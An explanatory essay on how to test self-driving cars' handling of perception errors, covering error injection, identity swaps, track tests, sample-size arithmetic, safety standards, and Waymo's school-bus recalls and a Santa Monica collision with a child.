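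Replaying a crash also can't show how the software would handle one that hasn't happened, which was the main weakness of Uber's re-simulation of the Tempe crash. To help with this, testers could vary the pedestrian's speed, clothing and starting point a thousand times, and keep some of the variations secret from the engineers who fix the software.

### Putting the errors in on purpose

Ordinary simulation often gives the planner perfect information, so it can't show how the planner responds to misidentification. In error injection, testers deliberately corrupt that information. They delete a pedestrian for two seconds, label her a bicycle, or change her label every few frames, and then record what the car does. Uber could have used such a test to discover that its software discarded an object's history each time the label changed, before its classifier made that mistake on a public road.

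Injecting random errors may be a poor way to find dangerous ones, since most do no harm. *ML-based Fault Injection for Autonomous Vehicles* (Jha, Banerjee and colleagues, 2019) tested driving software from NVIDIA and Baidu. Several weeks of random injection found no safety-critical faults, but a method that first estimated which faults would matter in which situations found 561 in under four hours. Developers need this kind of search to find weaknesses, but they can't use its results to estimate how often the car will fail, because the search deliberately picks the worst cases.

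Injected errors also have to resemble real ones. If a tester picks a new label at random in every frame, the software can average the errors away within a fraction of a second. Most wrong labels in the Lyft data lasted too long for that, so testers should copy the length and order of errors from recordings of the actual classifier. Even then, injection shows only what happens after an error, not how often the detector makes one.

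### Changing only who is there

An identity-swap test changes who or what is moving but keeps the motion the same. For example, a simulated adult walks into the road from behind a van. In later runs, a child, a wheelchair user, a person carrying a ladder, and a large dog each follow the same path at the same pace. Since nothing else differs, any change in the car's response comes from the change in identity.

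Testers can make the swap in two places. If they change only the label that the planner receives, they test the planner, and would reveal one that passes close to a cyclist because the cyclist is labelled "car". If they redraw the figure in the simulated camera and lidar data, they also test the detector, which could show that the vehicle reacts late to a child because it detects her late.

The car may reasonably brake earlier for a child than for an adult, so the test shouldn't require identical responses. It should instead require that no person face a higher impact speed, or get less room, than an adult on the same path. The car could brake more gently for an animal but should still respond to it.

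The test covers only identities that somebody thought to include. Some of its scenes will be unnatural, because a wheelchair user does not step off a kerb as a walking adult does. A detector may also fail on a drawn child for reasons that don't apply to real children, so a surprising result needs checking against photographs.

### Dummies on a track

Track tests use the real car, sensors, brakes and tyres. They catch delays and reflections that a simulator may leave out, as the IIHS tests of reflective clothing did. They also show whether a simulated stop was realistic.

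The main limitation of tests with dummies is the small number of runs. If a car avoids a dummy five times out of five, the result is still consistent with a failure rate as high as 45%. Unlike people, dummies usually travel on a low platform at constant speed, and they do not hesitate, stumble or turn back. A manufacturer can also tune its software to a standard dummy, which could improve the test results without making the car safer around people.

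A track test can't produce a changing label on demand unless testers also inject errors into the car's software. Combining track tests with injected errors is probably the best final check before a car goes on the road. A real car approaches a dummy while the car's software receives the wrong label, and testers check whether the car brakes in time.

### One complete test for label flicker

A full test of how a car handles classification flicker could look like this. The speeds and limits are illustrative, but in a real test a developer or regulator should set them before the first run.

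| Part of the test | Specification |
| --- | --- |
| Scene | A simulated straight road at night. A person crosses from the left, away from any crosswalk, and would be in front of the car if it held its speed. |
| Varied at random | Car's speed (25 to 45 mph), walking speed (0.8 to 2 metres a second), distance at first detection (90 to 120 metres), clothing, and whether the person has a bicycle, pushchair or nothing |
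| Injected error | Positions stay accurate, but the label changes every 0.2 to 1.5 seconds between vehicle, bicycle, unknown and pedestrian. In half the runs it is never "pedestrian". |
| Comparison runs | The same scenes with a steady correct label, with a steady wrong label, and with a bush beside the lane whose label flickers |
| Pass criterion for people | No contact in any run, and the car starts to slow no more than half a second later than it does with the correct label |
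| Pass criterion for the bush | Braking harder than 3 metres per second squared in no more than 20 runs |
| Number of runs | 30,000 of each kind, or 120,000 in all |

A car at 45 mph travels about 10 metres in half a second. It needs another 51 metres to stop if it brakes at a moderate 4 metres per second squared, so it can meet the criterion even when it detects the person at 90 metres. The runs with a steady wrong label matter because a steady "bicycle" label might have done as much harm in Tempe as the changing labels did. The test includes the bush because a car could pass all the other runs by braking for every doubtful object.

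The runs last ten seconds each, which adds up to 333 hours of simulated driving. A hundred computers simulating in real time could finish them in under four hours. On a track, at five minutes a run, the same programme would take more than a year of continuous driving.

A second version of the test should remove the person for one or two seconds, as Cruise's software did when it dropped its track. Fully end-to-end networks need a different version, because they may have no label to change. Testers would have to alter the images until a separate classifier's output keeps changing, and then check the car's path.

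### How many runs are enough

The 30,000 runs come from a simple calculation. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of n independent runs without a failure is (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 5% gives the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean result. For small p, it works out at

p ≈ 3 ÷ n

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. A clean result in 30,000 runs therefore gives 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1 in 10,000. Each failure makes the requirement stricter.

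| Failures in the test | Runs to show a rate below 1 in 100 | Below 1 in 10,000 | Below 1 in a million |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 300 | 30,000 | 3 million |
| 1 | 470 | 47,000 | 4.7 million |
| 2 | 630 | 63,000 | 6.3 million |

The developer has to choose a row in advance, because adding runs until the results look good makes passing too likely. If engineers change the software after a failure, they have to restart the count with new random scenes, since the old ones are no longer a fair test.

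The runs must also be independent. Repeating one scene 30,000 times in a simulator that always produces the same result counts as only one run. A large total can also include too few runs for some groups. If one run in 50 includes a child, 30,000 runs without a failure include only 600 with a child, enough to show only that the failure rate for children is below 0.5%. It makes more sense to do 30,000 runs for each group that detectors tend to miss.

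Even a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 may be too high. In October 2025, Waymo's cars drove about two million miles a week, according to NHTSA. If, once every thousand miles, a fleet of that size met a pedestrian in its path whose classification kept changing, it would have 2,000 such encounters a week. At that failure rate, it would hit someone every five weeks on average.

Testing on the road alone takes far longer. Kalra and Paddock (2016), in the RAND Corporation's *Driving to Safety*, calculated that a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show that its fatality rate is no higher than that of US drivers. That figure is three divided by the US rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Simulation avoids the wait, but the 3/n bound then applies to the simulated world and doesn't measure how closely that world resembles a street.

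### What standards and regulations require

Two voluntary standards deal with these limits most directly. ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers harm that occurs when nothing in the system has broken, such as when a working camera fails to detect a person against a low sun. A developer has to identify such weaknesses and the conditions that trigger them, reduce the risk in known hazardous situations, and argue that the remaining risk from unknown ones is acceptably low.

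UL 4600, whose drafting Koopman led, requires a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that the vehicle is safe enough. It lists many topics the argument must address, including the choice of object categories and the ways perception can fail. Neither standard sets a maximum miss rate. Both require a developer to answer the right questions, but a weak answer can pass if the assessor does not challenge it.

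Regulations contain more numbers, mostly for easy cases. UN Regulation 157, which covers automated lane keeping, requires a car travelling at up to 60 km/h to avoid an unobstructed pedestrian who crosses in front of it at up to 5 km/h. A US rule on automatic emergency braking, as issued in 2024, specifies tests with adult and child dummies, as well as tests for false alarms in which the car drives over a steel plate and between parked cars. A system can pass all these tests and still fail when its classification of a pedestrian changes.

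The European Union's 2022 regulation on fully automated vehicles suggests an overall target of one death per ten million hours of operation. By the 3/n rule, demonstrating this on the road would take 30 million hours without a death, or 750 million miles at an average of 25 mph. An approval body therefore has to rely largely on simulation and the developer's argument before launch, and on monitoring afterwards.

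### What Waymo's record measures

Waymo's 82% reduction in injury crashes over more than 270 million driverless miles is the best evidence so far of how a driverless system performs overall. Waymo counts crashes regardless of fault, which avoids arguments about blame. It also groups crashes by how much they changed a vehicle's speed. That breakdown reasonably leaves out crashes with pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists, because a car barely slows when it hits a person. As a result, the breakdown is little help in assessing the risk to the people whom perception errors endanger most.

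The reduction reflects many advantages that Waymo's cars have over human drivers. Automation removes the risk of a driver drinking, texting or falling asleep, which alone would prevent many crashes. The figure shows that the cars are much safer than human drivers on the roads they use, but it does not measure how they behave when they are unsure what is in front of them, and most mistakes of that kind end without a crash.

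### Did the school-bus failures lie in perception?

Drivers in most of the United States must stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and its stop arm out, because children may be crossing. In autumn 2025, Waymo's cars repeatedly failed to stay stopped for these buses. Waymo recalled the software in 3,067 vehicles that December. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) contains the company's explanation.

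According to the filing, the affected cars had stopped or were stopping for a bus, then set off again too early. The software had a feature to keep cars from blocking priority vehicles, including school buses. A release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the software predicted what other road users intended to do. After that, it sometimes treated the waiting car as blocking the bus and moved it to clear the road.

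The failures behind the recall were in prediction and behaviour. The software recognised a reason to stop, but then misjudged the situation and acted on that judgement despite the bus's signals. The remedy gave staying put for an active school bus priority over getting out of the way. Cruise's software made a comparable error when it pulled over to clear the lane with a woman under the car. A test of stop-sign recognition like NIST's would not have caught either fault. Simulating a bus that keeps its stop arm out for a minute, in a few thousand street layouts, might well have caught Waymo's.

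Not every case fits that explanation. In the Atlanta incident that prompted the federal investigation, a Waymo stopped, then drove around the front of a bus and down its left side, passing close to children who were getting off. Waymo said the car could not see the flashing lights or the stop sign, according to *Feds ask Waymo about robotaxis repeatedly passing school buses in Austin*. If so, the failure was at least partly a perception problem. But the car had enough reason to wait because it had detected a large vehicle in its way with people around it.

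A third kind of failure occurred in Austin, Texas, on 12 January 2026, two months after the repair. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives a preliminary account. An empty Waymo was the first vehicle to stop for the bus. It then sent a remote worker in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The bus's red lights were flashing and two stop arms were out, but the worker answered "No" and the car drove past. Five human drivers also passed the bus.

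Stopping and asking was a good response to doubt. Treating the answer as final was not. Suppose the software gives active signals a probability of 90%, and remote workers wrongly answer "No" 2% of the time when the signals are on and correctly answer "No" 98% of the time when they are off. After a "No", the probability is still

0.9 × 0.02 ÷ (0.9 × 0.02 + 0.1 × 0.98) ≈ 16%

which is far too high for driving past children. The car could have sent the question to a second worker or waited for the arms to fold. Testers should inject wrong human answers as well as wrong labels, because the remote worker is part of the system.

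### Did the repair work?

Waymo decided on the repair on 30 October 2025 and installed it between 5 and 17 November. On 20 November a lawyer for Austin's schools wrote that five more incidents had followed the software updates, as Carrier Management (2025) reported. One car had passed a bus while a student was still in the road. The district asked Waymo to stop operating around schools at pick-up and drop-off times. Waymo declined, saying it believed its fixes were sufficient, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025).

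The letter was weak evidence against the repair, because Waymo had finished installing it only three days earlier. Stronger evidence came a year later, in November 2026, when NHTSA opened an inquiry covering 2,895 vehicles into whether the recall had worked. Most of the incidents NHTSA had identified took place after the repair was supposedly complete, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026).

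The repair may still have helped, even though most of the incidents came after it. The installation ended only eight weeks after the first known incident, while the period since the installation had lasted almost a year. If there were 20 incidents before the repair and 21 after, for example, most would have come after it, but the weekly rate would still have fallen sharply. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) points out that outsiders cannot check this because NHTSA treats the total as confidential. Waymo says it has had no citations since March.

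Citations undercount violations. Education Week (2026) reports that cameras mounted on the buses recorded the Austin violations. Similar incidents could easily go unnoticed in places without such cameras. It would be more useful to know how many stopped school buses Waymo's cars met and what share they passed illegally. If the fleet met 3,000 stopped buses a week, ten weeks without a violation would show a failure rate below 1 in 10,000.

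The evidence shows that the repair was incomplete. In KQED's *Waymo Under Federal Investigation After Robotaxi Strikes Child Outside Elementary School*, Billy Riggs, a professor at the University of San Francisco, argued that Waymo was not entirely at fault in every incident, but that a fleet that receives software patches "shouldn't repeat the same error twice". The January incident suggests that a patched fleet can repeat an error because the same illegal act can have several causes, and a patch removes only the one that engineers have found.

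The NTSB is investigating the Austin incidents separately. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, Koopman expects the agency's final report to take 12 to 24 months. Rivers (2026) reports in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* that Waymo has recalled all 4,488 of its cars for two other faults. Some had entered closed freeway lanes, and some had failed to stay stopped for police hand signals. The second fault resembles the school-bus failures because in both, a car stopped correctly but then moved off too soon.

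### The child in Santa Monica

On 23 January 2026, at about 8:30 a.m., an empty Waymo hit a nine-year-old girl near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California, causing minor injuries. She had got out of a car in a queue of traffic and run across the road from behind a large SUV, in front of the Waymo. The Waymo was travelling at 17 mph in a 25 mph school zone, about 40 feet (12 metres) beyond the end of a 15 mph zone, according to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026).

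Perception seems to have worked. Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) says the software detected her as soon as she began to emerge, and that the car braked to under 6 mph before it hit her. The company's model estimates that a fully attentive human driver in the same situation would have hit her at about 14 mph. If these figures are right, the car reacted much better than a person would have.

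The comparison covers reactions, but a driver also chooses a speed beforehand. Braking from 17 mph to 6 mph takes the same distance as stopping from √(17² − 6²), or about 16 mph. If the car had been going 15 mph and had started braking at the same point, it would have stopped just short of her. This assumes she ran out the same distance ahead, and the investigation could change the figures, but the margin was clearly small.

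NHTSA is asking whether the car drove cautiously enough near a school at drop-off time, with other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles nearby. Many parents would have driven faster, and Riggs notes that Waymo's cars obey speed limits that human drivers often ignore in school zones. Still, slowing by 2 mph for another hundred metres would have delayed the empty car by less than two seconds. Omitting so small a precaution can turn a misfortune into an ethical failure, but whether it did here depends on what the software had detected on that street.

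NHTSA also asked how Waymo's cars detect and classify children and groups of children. The public copy of Waymo's reply leaves out the answer.

### Rare errors in a good average

A strong overall record can hide a rare fault almost completely. Suppose human drivers would have had 1,000 injury crashes over some distance, and a driverless fleet had 180. If a school-bus fault then caused five more crashes, each injuring a child, the fleet's total would rise to 185, and its advantage would fall only from 82% to 81.5%. If the fault made cars pass school buses without hitting anyone, the injury-crash figure would not change.

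A record with no injuries would not settle the matter either. If a fleet drove 270 million miles without hurting a child at a school bus, the 3/n rule would put the rate below one per 90 million miles. Americans drive more than three trillion miles a year, so a rate at that limit across all US traffic would mean over 33,000 injured children annually. The true rate is surely far lower, but the mileage alone can't show that.

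Companies could close much of this gap by publishing how often their cars meet each kind of hazard and how often they respond wrongly, including when nobody gets hurt. Useful numbers would be illegal passes per thousand stopped buses, late braking per thousand children near the kerb, and the share of pedestrians lost by the software that it detects again before the car moves. Such errors are far more common than injuries, so a fault would show up sooner, possibly before it hurt anyone.
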